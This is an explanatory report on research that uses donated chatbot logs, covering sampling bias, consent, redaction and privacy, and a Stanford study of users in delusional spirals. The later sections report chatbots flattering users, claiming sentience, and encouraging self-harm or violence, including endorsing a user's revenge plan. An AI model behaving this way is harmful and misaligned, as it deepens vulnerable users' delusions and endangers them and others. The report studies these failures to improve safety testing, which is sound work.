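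The comparison doesn't measure the observer effect, though. WildChat's users went to a separate website, and many may have kept their longer projects and personal conversations in an ordinary ChatGPT account, which alone could make their WildChat conversations shorter. Donation doesn't entirely prevent self-censorship, because donors can delete embarrassing conversations before requesting the export. Still, a donor who deletes ten conversations from three years of use leaves researchers much more than someone who avoided writing anything embarrassing in the first place.

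### What one company's categories hid

OpenAI had already reported that most ChatGPT use isn't for work. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors, personal conversations also made up most of the total in each country, between 55% and 64%. The more original findings come from examining what OpenAI's topic categories contain. "Practical Guidance", for example, can cover both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice.

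Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore used software to group similar conversations in each country without preset topics. The largest group was translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and health in India and Brazil. Religious questions were common in Nigeria and Pakistan but weren't among the 15 largest groups in India or Brazil. A tester who relied on OpenAI's categories would have little reason to check how ChatGPT handles religious advice in Nigeria.

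They also found that people increasingly used ChatGPT to express feelings or share personal matters. In company statistics, such a rise could mean that existing users had changed or that different kinds of people had joined. With complete histories, the researchers could compare 449 donors' first three active months with their last three. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81% of the donors. People may have learned that ChatGPT gives better answers when it knows more about them, or newer models may have prompted them to share more, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

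When a researcher checked a sample, only 35% of the conversations the model had labelled expressive actually were, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the model's totals as upper limits. Most of the errors were requests that contained some personal disclosure. If people began adding more personal detail to ordinary requests, the measured rise would partly reflect that change.

One of the researchers also read 100 of the expressive conversations from each country and found that purely emotional ones were rare. One person listed their symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another, in Nigeria, asked what to do after paying a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying. Safety tests are mostly in English and often treat emotional support and practical help as separate subjects. In India, 69% of expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89% of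 those in which people gave ChatGPT a task. The gap arose mainly because the topics differed. A test in which a frightened person asks ChatGPT in Hindi about a medicine would be closer to how these donors use it.

### Who is missing from the samples

Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users. Only four of InVivoGPT's 300 donors were 65 or older, and 77% of the Indian donors on Clickworker were men. Many Clickworker participants are students, and all of them do paid online tasks. Making money online was among the five largest topics in India and Pakistan, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that recruiting through Clickworker may have inflated its share. InVivoGPT's entry rule also excluded light users. The median donor in the four-country study had 60 conversations, so at least half of that study's donors would not have qualified for InVivoGPT.

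Crowdworkers' logs can contain questions copied from other researchers' surveys. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 tasks. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help answer at least one study, but they did so in only 1% of the tasks. That is too rare to distort a count of common topics. But a worker may have copied a question about suicidal thoughts from a questionnaire, so researchers looking for rare crises need to read the conversation before counting it.

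A complete ChatGPT history also leaves out a person's use of other chatbots. Of those 408 workers, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month, including Gemini, Claude, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. If someone does her homework with ChatGPT and talks to a Character.AI companion in the evenings, her donated history would show only the homework. Researchers would also miss people who use AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine.

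Many people who qualify for a donation study never donate. The workers in this comparison had donated their histories to an earlier study by some of the same researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, which is one of the few to publish its drop-out figures:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Consented and answered both screening questions | 4,600 |
| Used ChatGPT at least weekly | 2,985 |
| Had also had an account for at least a month | 2,884 |
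| Completed the study and donated a ChatGPT history | 767 |
| Later added their Prolific records | 425 |

Of the 2,884 people who had agreed to take part and met the requirements, only 27% donated. The other 2,117 may have objected to sharing their chats, failed to get the export to work or lost interest, and the figures don't separate these reasons. The real refusal rate could be higher, because people who disliked the idea from the start may never have opened the study.

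In the last stage, several months later, the researchers invited the 767 donors to upload a record of the tasks they had done on Prolific, and 425 did. (One sentence in the supplement calls these 425 files ChatGPT histories, but the invitation asked for the Prolific records.) The donors who returned had used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't, with a median of roughly one conversation every four days in both groups. This is good evidence that the second round of drop-out did little to change the sample. The researchers could compare the two groups only because they already had every donor's chat history. They have no logs from the 2,117 people who left in the first round, so they can't tell whether those people had more to hide.

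### How many donors a rare harm requires

Suppose that ChatGPT seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of its users at some point, and that the harm is visible in their logs. A study of 300 randomly chosen users, the number in InVivoGPT, would have only a 26% chance of including at least one affected user (1 − 0.999^300). With 1,252 users, the chance rises to 71%. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, the same rate of harm would affect 1.2 million people.

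Finding no harm in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If none of 300 randomly chosen users had suffered a particular harm, it could still affect up to about 1 in 100 users, at the usual 95% confidence. For 1,252 users, the limit is about 1 in 420.

The calculation leaves out selection bias. If shame or distress made harmed users half as likely to donate, the chance of including at least one case would fall to about 14% for 300 donors and 47% for 1,252. Anger at the company could instead make them more likely to donate. Researchers can't correct for either effect unless they know how harm affects the decision to donate.

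A study would need about 3,000 donors to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. At InVivoGPT's rates of $5 for the conversations and $2 for the survey, that would cost $21,000 before platform fees, which a medium-sized grant could cover. Recruitment would be harder, because at the Pennsylvania study's completion rate, about 18,000 people would have to answer the screening questions. Even the three cases expected on average would reveal very little about how the harm develops.

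### Paying with a report, or buying from a broker

Instead of cash, *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a personal report on their year of chatbot use, modelled on Spotify's annual summary for listeners. In about six weeks, 82 American adults contributed 48,495 conversations from ChatGPT and Claude. They could delete any part of their history before the analysis began. Software then replaced names and contact details, and an OpenAI model wrote the reports under an agreement that OpenAI would keep none of the data. The researchers stored only the resulting analysis.

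Keeping no conversations protects donors much better than storing three years of them on a server, though some people still hesitated because they feared being judged. It also makes the results hard to check. Fang and colleagues report that 73% of participants showed signs of relying too much on AI. But their system instructed the model to be "witty, slightly ruthless" and produced three "red flags" for every participant, so even someone with healthy habits would have received three. The 73% figure shows which criticism the model made most often, and can't establish how many people have a problem. Without the conversations, nobody can redo the analysis with a better definition of overreliance.

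The method also has a drawback for safety research: Fang and colleagues analysed only the first 400 characters of each user message and none of the chatbot's replies, so they couldn't see whether it had answered well or badly. A similar tool could analyse both sides of the conversation. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) also offers donors of ChatGPT or Claude histories an analysis of their use in return, which suggests that this approach can attract donors for more than one study.

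Researchers can also obtain chat histories from a data broker. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used data from Measure Protocol, which pays people to share records of their online behaviour. The collection covers 2,626 Americans and more than 1.1 million prompts from only four months of 2025. It includes Google's Gemini as well as ChatGPT, although just 3,000 of the roughly 84,000 conversations about money and health that the researchers analysed came from Gemini.

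The donors in this collection chose to share their histories, and the researchers received the histories without direct identifiers. A broker saves a research team months of recruitment, and this one supplied twice as many people as the four-country study had. But the donors have no contact with the researchers, who work for the consulting firm Stripe Partners. A donor who regretted sharing would probably have to approach the broker, which has a commercial interest in keeping the data.

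### Promises about withdrawal and reuse

A donor may change her mind after a divorce or a change of job. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella told recruits that they could withdraw, but in describing the consent process they don't say whether the team would then delete a history it had already received. Karnam and colleagues describe informed consent and a limit on storage but don't mention withdrawal.

The 36 undergraduates in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* had the right to withdraw at any time, but because the researchers kept no link between donors and histories, students could in practice withdraw only before uploading their files, as the consent form warned. Students received $10, plus $2 for each friend they referred. The researchers plan to release the de-identified conversations publicly, although the consent form referred to sharing data "in aggregated form". Students could reasonably have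 expected from this wording that others would see statistics and not their messages.

Kiran Garimella worked on both this study and the four-country one, where he and Roy Chowdhury decided not to release the chat histories publicly. They considered the risk of re-identification too high for histories spanning several years, and donors had agreed to research but not to publication. Anyone can download their labels for each conversation, such as its topic and month, along with the donor's age, gender and country. Academics can apply for part of the text, under an agreement that forbids re-identification, redistribution and commercial use. This lets others check the calculations without exposing every donor's messages, but they can check the labels only if they receive enough of the text.

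Reuse raises a related problem. Donors in the four countries agreed to research on how people use conversational AI, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) has since used the same group's histories to examine the safety of ChatGPT's medical answers. Few donors would probably object, and reuse spares other people from giving up their data. The Pennsylvania follow-up is more questionable because its invitation didn't tell people that the researchers had chosen them for having donated their chats. The consent form mentioned only that the team might link their answers to "prior research records". The team then used the chats to see who had relied on ChatGPT in paid studies, including some that prohibited it. An ethics board approved the procedure, but a worker might well have refused if the form had described it plainly.

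Utrecht University addressed a similar danger before any data was collected. The students' logs could have revealed cheating, so the university promised in writing never to make the researchers hand over the logs in cases of fraud or plagiarism. The promise binds the institution those students had most reason to fear, though it wouldn't bind a court.

Researchers could also delete a donor's history at her request without keeping her name on file. Each donor would receive a random code when she uploaded her history, and the researchers would store the code with the file. To have the history deleted, she would send them the code. She would have to keep the code safe, and it would be of little use once the researchers had published her conversations.

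## A study of Character.AI users and the control donors want

Karnam and colleagues required their ChatGPT donors to share every conversation in the export. A study of Character.AI, where people talk to characters such as a romantic partner, a therapist or a hero from a novel, let donors choose which conversations to share and cut passages from them before the researchers received anything. This protects donors but also lets them remove the parts safety researchers most need to see.

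### How the donation worked

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, recruited American adults on Prolific who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The researchers paid $4 for a ten-minute survey, which 1,131 people completed. Of these, 237 (21%) also donated conversations for another $20. The donations contained 464,687 messages, an average of nearly 2,000 per donor.

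Donors installed a Chrome extension that ran entirely on their own computer and saved their conversations to a file there. They could then read the file, redact anything sensitive and upload the rest at the end of the survey. Unlike ChatGPT users, they didn't have to wait for an export link.

However, donors have to trust an extension that can read web pages. In the Chrome Web Store listing for the *Chatbot Data Donation Tool*, which includes the lead author's email address, the developer declares that the tool handles website content and doesn't sell users' data. Few donors could check this. Zhang and colleagues also expect that the extension skewed their sample towards people who are comfortable with computers. Donors controlled only the copy they gave to the researchers, not the logs on Character.AI's servers.

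The donated conversations were more intimate than the survey answers suggested. Only 11.8% of survey participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions, romantic role-play in 68.0%, and risky or dark role-play in 30.7%. Some of this was fiction, so the last figure doesn't show how many sessions put anyone in danger. But users also wrote about childhood trauma and suicidal thoughts, and people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. The study can't establish whether companion chatbots cause the lower well-being or people who are already unhappy seek them out.

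### Who donated, and how the researchers corrected for it

Zhang and colleagues compared the donors with the people who only answered the survey. The percentages below, derived from their results, show how the odds of donating changed with each characteristic when the others stayed the same.

| Characteristic | Change in the odds of donating |
|---|---|
| Being single | +49% |
| More willingness to tell chatbots personal things | +46% |
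| Longer use of Character.AI | +28% |
| Higher well-being | −17% |
| More intense use | −43% |

All the figures except the first are for one unit on the study's own scales, so their sizes aren't comparable. (One sentence in the supplement has donors using chatbots more intensely than the others, but the table of results and its caption show the opposite.)

The well-being result is encouraging for safety research because it suggests that unhappy users were not avoiding donation. However, the people who used the chatbot most intensively were the least likely to donate, which is a problem for that research. They may have had more to read through before sharing, or more to be embarrassed about.

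Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to allow for such differences. The economist James Heckman developed it for problems such as estimating what determines women's wages when researchers have wage data only for women with jobs. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues had chat logs only from users who donated them.

The correction first uses everyone in the survey to estimate each person's chance of donating. It then analyses the donors alone, adding a term for how unexpected each donation was. If someone with a 10% chance of donating did so anyway, she probably had a reason that the survey didn't measure. If that reason is also related to her well-being, the extra term should absorb its influence:

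expected well-being of a donor = prediction from her characteristics + c × φ(t)/Φ(t)

Φ(t) is her estimated chance of donating, and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. The ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) is about 1.8 for someone with a 10% chance, 0.8 at 50% and 0.2 at 90%, so the least expected donors get the largest adjustment. The data determine c, which is zero if the unmeasured reasons for donating are unrelated to well-being.

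The method works best when some factor affects the decision to donate but not the outcome. Researchers could create such a factor by randomly offering some people $10 and others $30 to donate. Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of donating from length of use, gender, age and being single, all of which also appear in their analysis of well-being. Their correction therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. It also leaves out self-disclosure and intensity of use, although both predicted donation.

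The full survey is a more reassuring check because it didn't depend on donated logs. Companionship was associated with lower well-being among all 1,131 participants, as it was in the donated logs. But neither analysis can recover passages that donors removed.

### What redaction takes out

A user might tell her companion chatbot that she has stopped eating, and it might reply that it is proud of her for taking control. If she redacts only her own message, the reply looks like harmless encouragement. If she redacts both, researchers can't see a serious failure, and the chatbot looks safer than it was. Redacted passages, like deleted chats, probably differ from what remains.

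Other studies have the same problem. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants used a study chatbot for about two weeks and could redact individual queries, which the researchers then deleted. If the chatbot's flattery depended on something a user had said earlier, redacting that query could remove the explanation.

Letting donors choose which whole conversations to share creates larger gaps in the data. The Character.AI and Replika users in *When Chatbots Accommodate* decided which transcripts to donate, and after exclusions the researchers had only about two transcripts per Character.AI user. A user could have shared a pleasant chat and withheld chats from a relationship that was hurting her. The transcripts also lacked the settings that define each character, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of Character.AI's model from those of the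 creator's instructions.

A donation tool could reduce the damage by marking each place where a donor removes text and recording the number of words removed and a broad reason, such as "health" or "another person". Researchers could then see whether the gaps tend to follow signs of distress. Giving a reason should be optional, because even a broad reason reveals some information.

Donors may also be poor at protecting their own privacy. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could edit the transcript freely before submitting it, a second could edit it with suggestions from an AI system, and a third couldn't edit it. The AI system highlighted identifying details and offered to replace them with a placeholder or something vaguer, such as "recently" for "in 2020".

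Free editing increased the number of identifying details by 2.6%, because people mostly corrected typos, changed answers or added explanations. The suggestions cut identifying details by 41.2% with no significant loss in answer quality. With the suggestions, the quarter of participants with the most identifying details removed 36% of them, while the quarter with the fewest removed 62%.

These were 19-minute interviews about work, and everyone who could edit also agreed to share the unedited version, so the topic can't have felt very private. People with years of companion chats might behave differently. Still, the approach suits safety research because it prompts donors to edit details like their employer's name rather than the description of their distress. The suggestions came from OpenAI's models, so a tool that promises to keep chats on the donor's device would need a model that runs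 there.

### Contextual integrity and an experiment with 300 ChatGPT users

Few people will want to check thousands of messages, so donors also rely on rules about what happens to their logs. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which rules matter to 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. As a group, they rated these conversations more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less so than texts and phone calls. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 27% had used it for mental health support.

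Contextual integrity, the theory behind the experiment, can explain this apparent inconsistency. Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who proposed it, judges whether information has been shared appropriately for its setting by five things: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the conditions under which it is shared, which she calls the transmission principle. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist but not to her employer. In the same way, someone can tell ChatGPT about her depression and still object if a stranger reads the conversation.

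Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Tran and colleagues randomly varied seven details:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a university researcher
- the recipient's location (the US, the EU or China)
- the purpose, such as advertising or studying the risks of AI
- the conversations involved, such as those about health or work
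- whether anyone had told the user or asked for consent
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed identifying details

Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was, from 0 to 100. Only the last three details had detectable effects:

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, compared with asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
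| User told, compared with asked for consent | −0.37 (not detectable) | +0.23 (not detectable) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | +1.12 (not detectable) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that informed consent matters to users. Their figures support the narrower claim that secrecy bothered participants, who rated sharing about equally appropriate whether users were told or asked. This doesn't justify skipping consent, because participants disliked sharing in both cases. In the baseline scenario, an American hospital received anonymous conversations with the user's consent and without identifying details. This scored about 41 out of 100 for appropriateness, and would have scored about 34 with none of the three safeguards. The safeguards made sharing somewhat less objectionable but didn't persuade most participants.

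### Do users care who receives their logs?

Tran and colleagues found no detectable effect of the recipient or the purpose. This does not show that a university's reputation makes no difference to users, or that a company may as well sell logs to advertisers.

One reason is that the experiment measured the recipient's effect imprecisely. There were seven recipients, so each appeared in far fewer scenarios than either version of a yes-or-no detail such as anonymity. If changing the recipient had lowered appropriateness by two points, about as much as leaving in identifying details did, the experiment would have detected it less than half the time. Tran and colleagues think they are more likely to have missed real effects than to have found false ones. Still, the result makes a large average effect unlikely. An insurance company could plausibly have scored anywhere from 1.9 points lower than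 the hospital to 2.5 points higher.

Opposing views can also cancel out in an average, as they would if half the participants trusted hospitals more than technology companies and the other half felt the reverse. Participants who object to any sharing may have given every recipient a low score. The scenarios also described a transfer that someone else had already made, whereas a donor decides for herself and may think harder about who is asking.

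When people can set conditions on a donation, many restrict its purpose. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming votes and then invited them to donate the conversation to train an open-source AI model. Half saw a dashboard on which they had to choose what to share, for which purposes, where to store it and for how long. Of these 102 people, 67.6% allowed only academic research, which excluded commercial use, 59.8% wanted deletion once the research had served its purpose, and 68.6% wanted storage in Switzerland or the EU. The dashboard may have prompted preferences that people would not otherwise have expressed.

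The dashboard didn't noticeably increase donation, with 93.1% agreeing to donate with it and 90.3% without it. So many people were already willing that it had little room to help. The donation was simulated, and a couple of questions about a referendum reveal much less than a year of chats with a romantic chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people would donate companion chats.

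People's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people were willing to donate data, but only about a third of those completed the donation, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. Technical trouble may explain the difference as much as second thoughts do. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had language models predict how 1,000 people, including some of Tran and colleagues' participants, answered questions about sharing data. A person's general attitude to privacy was often not the most useful information for these predictions. Because the models predicted survey answers, the study doesn't show what people do with real logs.

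A better test would be to invite people to donate real chats and randomly vary whether the recipient is a university, a charity or an AI company. Comparing how many people complete the donation for each recipient would show how much the recipient matters to them.

### What donors can control

"User control" can refer to different powers, and a study may give donors one but not another. Zhang and colleagues let donors control what their donation contained, while Wildemann and Ambach's dashboard also covered what would happen to it afterwards.

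| What the donor decides | Example | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| Which chats to share | Zhang and colleagues | Whole relationships or crises may be missing |
| Which passages to remove | Zhang and colleagues | Replies may lose the context that makes them harmful |
| Which uses to allow | Wildemann and Ambach | Researchers must track each donor's permissions |
| How long researchers keep the data | Wildemann and Ambach | Nobody can recheck the results after deletion |
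| Whether to withdraw | *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* | The data may no longer match published results |
| Whether to allow a new use | Dynamic consent | Researchers must stay in contact with donors |

Dynamic consent, which comes from medical research, lets donors see how researchers use their data and change their permissions over time, instead of agreeing once to everything. It would suit chat logs well, because a collection made to study loneliness may later interest people who study political persuasion. Researchers would need a rule for donors who don't answer a request to approve a new use. Treating silence as refusal protects donors better, although the collection would shrink as people changed their email addresses and missed the requests.

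Payment terms can also discourage participants from withdrawing. In the sycophancy study, participants could withdraw by emailing the coordinator, who would delete their data, but they lost the whole $75 payment if they left early. Someone who regretted a conversation on day thirteen would have had a strong reason not to withdraw before the end.

If a study can't offer every kind of control, it should prioritize letting donors choose which chats to share. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) consistently preferred deleting selected conversations to deleting everything. Of those asked about a button for deleting single conversations, 46% had already used one to remove emotionally sensitive chats. Participants were less enthusiastic about chatbots that process everything on the user's device, largely because they didn't understand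 how this works. A donation tool should therefore explain its protection in plain words, such as "Your computer removes these passages, so we never receive them."

### When the log contains a friend's medical history

A donor can consent only for herself, but *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) notes that people also tell chatbots about their friends and families, often without those people's knowledge. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle such information, cites a journalist who pasted other people's WhatsApp messages into a chatbot for help with an article.

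A hypothetical donor, Ana, asks her companion chatbot how to help her friend Marta, who teaches at Ana's school. Marta was hospitalized in March after she stopped taking lithium for bipolar disorder. The chatbot replies that many people feel better without lithium. A safety researcher would want this exchange because the advice is dangerous, but Marta told Ana about her illness in confidence and never agreed to take part in a study.

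Asking Marta for permission would be the most respectful course, but Ana would have to admit that she had discussed Marta's illness with a chatbot. She also couldn't ask everyone she had mentioned in three years of chats. Leaving the conversation out would protect Marta, but the dangerous advice would go unrecorded. If every donor did the same, a study of companion chatbots would miss much of what people talk about, because their problems often involve someone else.

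Removing Marta's name isn't enough, because a colleague would recognise a teacher who went into hospital in March. If Ana also removes the school, Marta's job and the month, the log still shows that a friend stopped taking lithium and that the chatbot approved, which is nearly all researchers need to judge the reply. Replacing the illness with "a health problem" would protect Marta further but hide why the advice was dangerous. The best compromise is to keep the medicine and the reply, remove everything that points to Marta, and leave the conversation out if she would still be recognisable.

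Ana may not think of this herself, since people in Li and colleagues' experiment who edited without help rarely removed even their own details. Donation software should therefore look for passages about other people and ask the donor about them, and researchers should paraphrase such passages when they publish. Ethics boards have reason to insist on this. US rules for federally funded research define a human subject as a living person about whom researchers obtain identifiable private information, so Marta could count as one. A board can waive her consent if the risk to her is minimal and asking her isn't practicable. But she can't withdraw from a study she doesn't know about, so the researchers have to protect her before Ana uploads anything.

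## The Stanford study of 19 users who reported harm

People who lose touch with reality while talking to a chatbot are rare enough that a study of a few hundred ordinary users will find very few of them. A team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University looked for such people directly and obtained logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). The team had to wait for people to come forward, whereas OpenAI can search its users' conversations for possible signs of psychosis or mania, as it did for its 2025 estimate.

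Moore had earlier tested chatbots as therapists by sending them invented messages. Mills Rodrigo reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) that Moore then decided simulations weren't enough. He wanted to see how "delusional spirals" develop. In these spirals, a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's agreement reinforce each other over a long period.

### How the logs reached the researchers

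Some participants answered an online survey open from September 2025 to January 2026, and journalists referred others whose stories they had covered. Many more came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group that Etienne Brisson founded after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off relatives. The group removed identifiers from logs before passing them on. Participants' relatives supplied some of the logs.

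A support group can reach people who would not answer a university survey, and its members may more readily trust someone whose family has been through the same thing. But Brisson also collects cases as evidence for regulation, so people who blame the chatbot are probably more likely to contact him than people who blame themselves.

The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, files they couldn't read and logs without signs of delusion. The last rule suits a study of delusions, but it excludes people a chatbot harmed in other ways. It also guarantees that all the remaining logs show signs of delusion, so that result isn't a finding. Only four participants gave their age and gender, so nobody can tell from this sample who is most at risk.

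The logs varied widely in length and format. One participant supplied 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and another supplied only 125. Ten sent the data file from ChatGPT's export, while eight sent PDF or Word documents without usable timestamps or model names. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

Even the complete exports needed some interpretation. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which gains a branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for a new answer. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation, normally the one the user had ended on. They also dropped hidden messages, which typically come from the system or its tools and can influence the visible reply. These choices make the logs readable but remove some evidence of whether the user or the chatbot was leading the conversation. If a user asked for a new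 answer five times until the chatbot agreed that he had invented faster-than-light travel, the chosen branch would show only the agreement.

### Labelling 391,562 messages

The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, too many for the researchers to read. They defined 28 codes, which are labels for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a code.

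To check the model, people labelled 560 messages without seeing its answers. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Given how often the model and the people each applied a label, chance alone would have produced agreement on 48.9% of the messages:

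kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The model's agreement with the human raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.566. The human raters scored 0.613 among themselves on a related measure, so the disagreement is partly due to categories that are hard to apply. The model's kappa was only 0.08 on the code for whether the chatbot misrepresents its abilities.

The model's errors were also mostly false positives. Half of the 560 messages were selected at random, and in those 280 the model found the behaviour in question 49 times, while the human majority found it 25 times. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high on average, but halving them would not correct them because the error varies too much between codes.

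With that caution, over 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Over 45% of all messages, including the users', showed signs of delusion. Both figures weight participants equally, so the person with 121,415 messages doesn't dominate them.

The sycophancy figure includes some fairly ordinary behaviour, such as restating what the user has just said to show understanding. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, and therapists do it too. A more telling result is that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, including one that compared a user to Einstein.

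It's hard to know how unusual even that is without ordinary logs labelled in the same way. The researchers have published their labelling tool, so the teams that hold hundreds of donated ChatGPT histories could label those for comparison.

### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

Two researchers read every user message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, because such messages were so sensitive. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They didn't search the rest of the logs by hand for messages the model had missed, such as those that used a euphemism for suicide.

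| What the chatbot did | After suicidal or self-harm statements | After violent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A chart caption in the paper says the chatbots encouraged violence in 33.3% of the 82 violent statements, or about 27 cases, but the main text says 17%, or about 14. The summary on the researchers' website, which cites the published conference version, also gives 33.3%. The 17% may be an error, since it is almost the same as the share of violent statements that the chatbots discouraged. Even at 17%, the chatbots encouraged violence about as often as they discouraged it.

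In one exchange, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and endorsed taking revenge with her at his side if he still wanted to.

These percentages are based on few messages, and several can come from the same person in the same crisis. The manual check covered only what users wrote, so the labels for the chatbots' replies depend on the language model. Moore called such exchanges "edge cases" in an interview with Harrison Dupré for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The 69 suicidal messages were about 0.03% of the participants' messages, so a researcher who read a few hundred messages from each log could easily have missed them all.

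### What 19 volunteers can and can't establish

A single log is enough to prove that a chatbot can encourage a violent plan. With logs from 19 users, researchers can also study how such conversations develop, which helps people who write safety tests. One participant first used a chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Researchers who exclude role-play from donated chats, as some have, could miss a case like this.

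The study can't show how common delusional spirals are, because the participants volunteered after suffering harm and nobody knows how many similar users didn't volunteer. The Human Line Project's archive is larger, growing from 350 cases in March 2026 to almost 450 by June, but it has the same problem. Brisson says that only about 5% of the cases began with someone seeking therapy. This suggests that the danger isn't confined to therapy chatbots, although people already in therapy might be less likely to contact the project.

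The study also can't show what caused the delusions. It has no comparison group and no diagnoses, and most people's logs don't cover every chatbot they used. The researchers found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Harrison Dupré reported that both kinds of message "were found to double user engagement", which overstates the second figure and presents a correlation as an effect. Users who were already attached to the chatbot may have written more and also drawn more romantic replies from it.

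In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), the team later tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's by modelling how each side's influence on the other builds up and fades during a conversation. According to Mills Rodrigo, the work suggests that a user can have a strong immediate effect in starting a delusion, while the chatbot keeps it going over time. Because the model describes the order of messages in logs from people who all had delusions, it can't show whether the same people would have recovered sooner with a different chatbot.

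For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about similar experiences. Over half had first used a chatbot for practical work. Interviews can show what happened offline, such as a lost job or a sleepless week. But like the modelling, they don't give researchers a larger or more representative set of logs.

### Replaying the logs with newer models

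Most of the logs came from GPT-4o, so newer chatbots might no longer behave this way. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned logs from 18 of the users into a test. They selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages, gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which another language model judged. They then returned to the original conversation for the user's next message, so the test doesn't show how the user would have reacted to a better answer.

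| Source of the replies | Share with delusion-linked behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original logs | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The newer models' replies all look much better than those in the original logs, but so do new replies from GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals. The researchers had chosen passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would improve on the first. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's second attempt is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

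GPT-4o may also have done better because the test lacked the system instructions and the memory of earlier chats that users had in ChatGPT. The researchers can't measure how much this mattered, because they don't have the settings that OpenAI used at the time.

Longer chat histories made the models less safe. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is good evidence against relying on short tests. However, the researchers haven't released the longer passages because they couldn't reliably remove all identifying details. Other teams can therefore check the results for short passages but not the effect of longer histories.

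### Consent in a crisis and after a death

Someone in the middle of a delusion may agree to share her logs for reasons she later rejects. At least two participants felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. A person in that state might see a Stanford researcher as the audience she has been looking for. After recovering, she may be ashamed of what she wrote, or want others to learn from it. Researchers could ask for consent again some weeks later and keep the log out of the analysis until then.

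It also helps to let people take part without sharing their chat logs. SPIRALS, the research group behind these studies, still invites people to describe harmful experiences with chatbots and makes transcripts optional.

One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The dead can't consent, and the usual rules give them little protection. The US definition of a human subject covers only living people, and the GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data, although EU countries can make their own rules for it. An ethics board may therefore give more consideration to a living friend who appears in the log than to the user who died.

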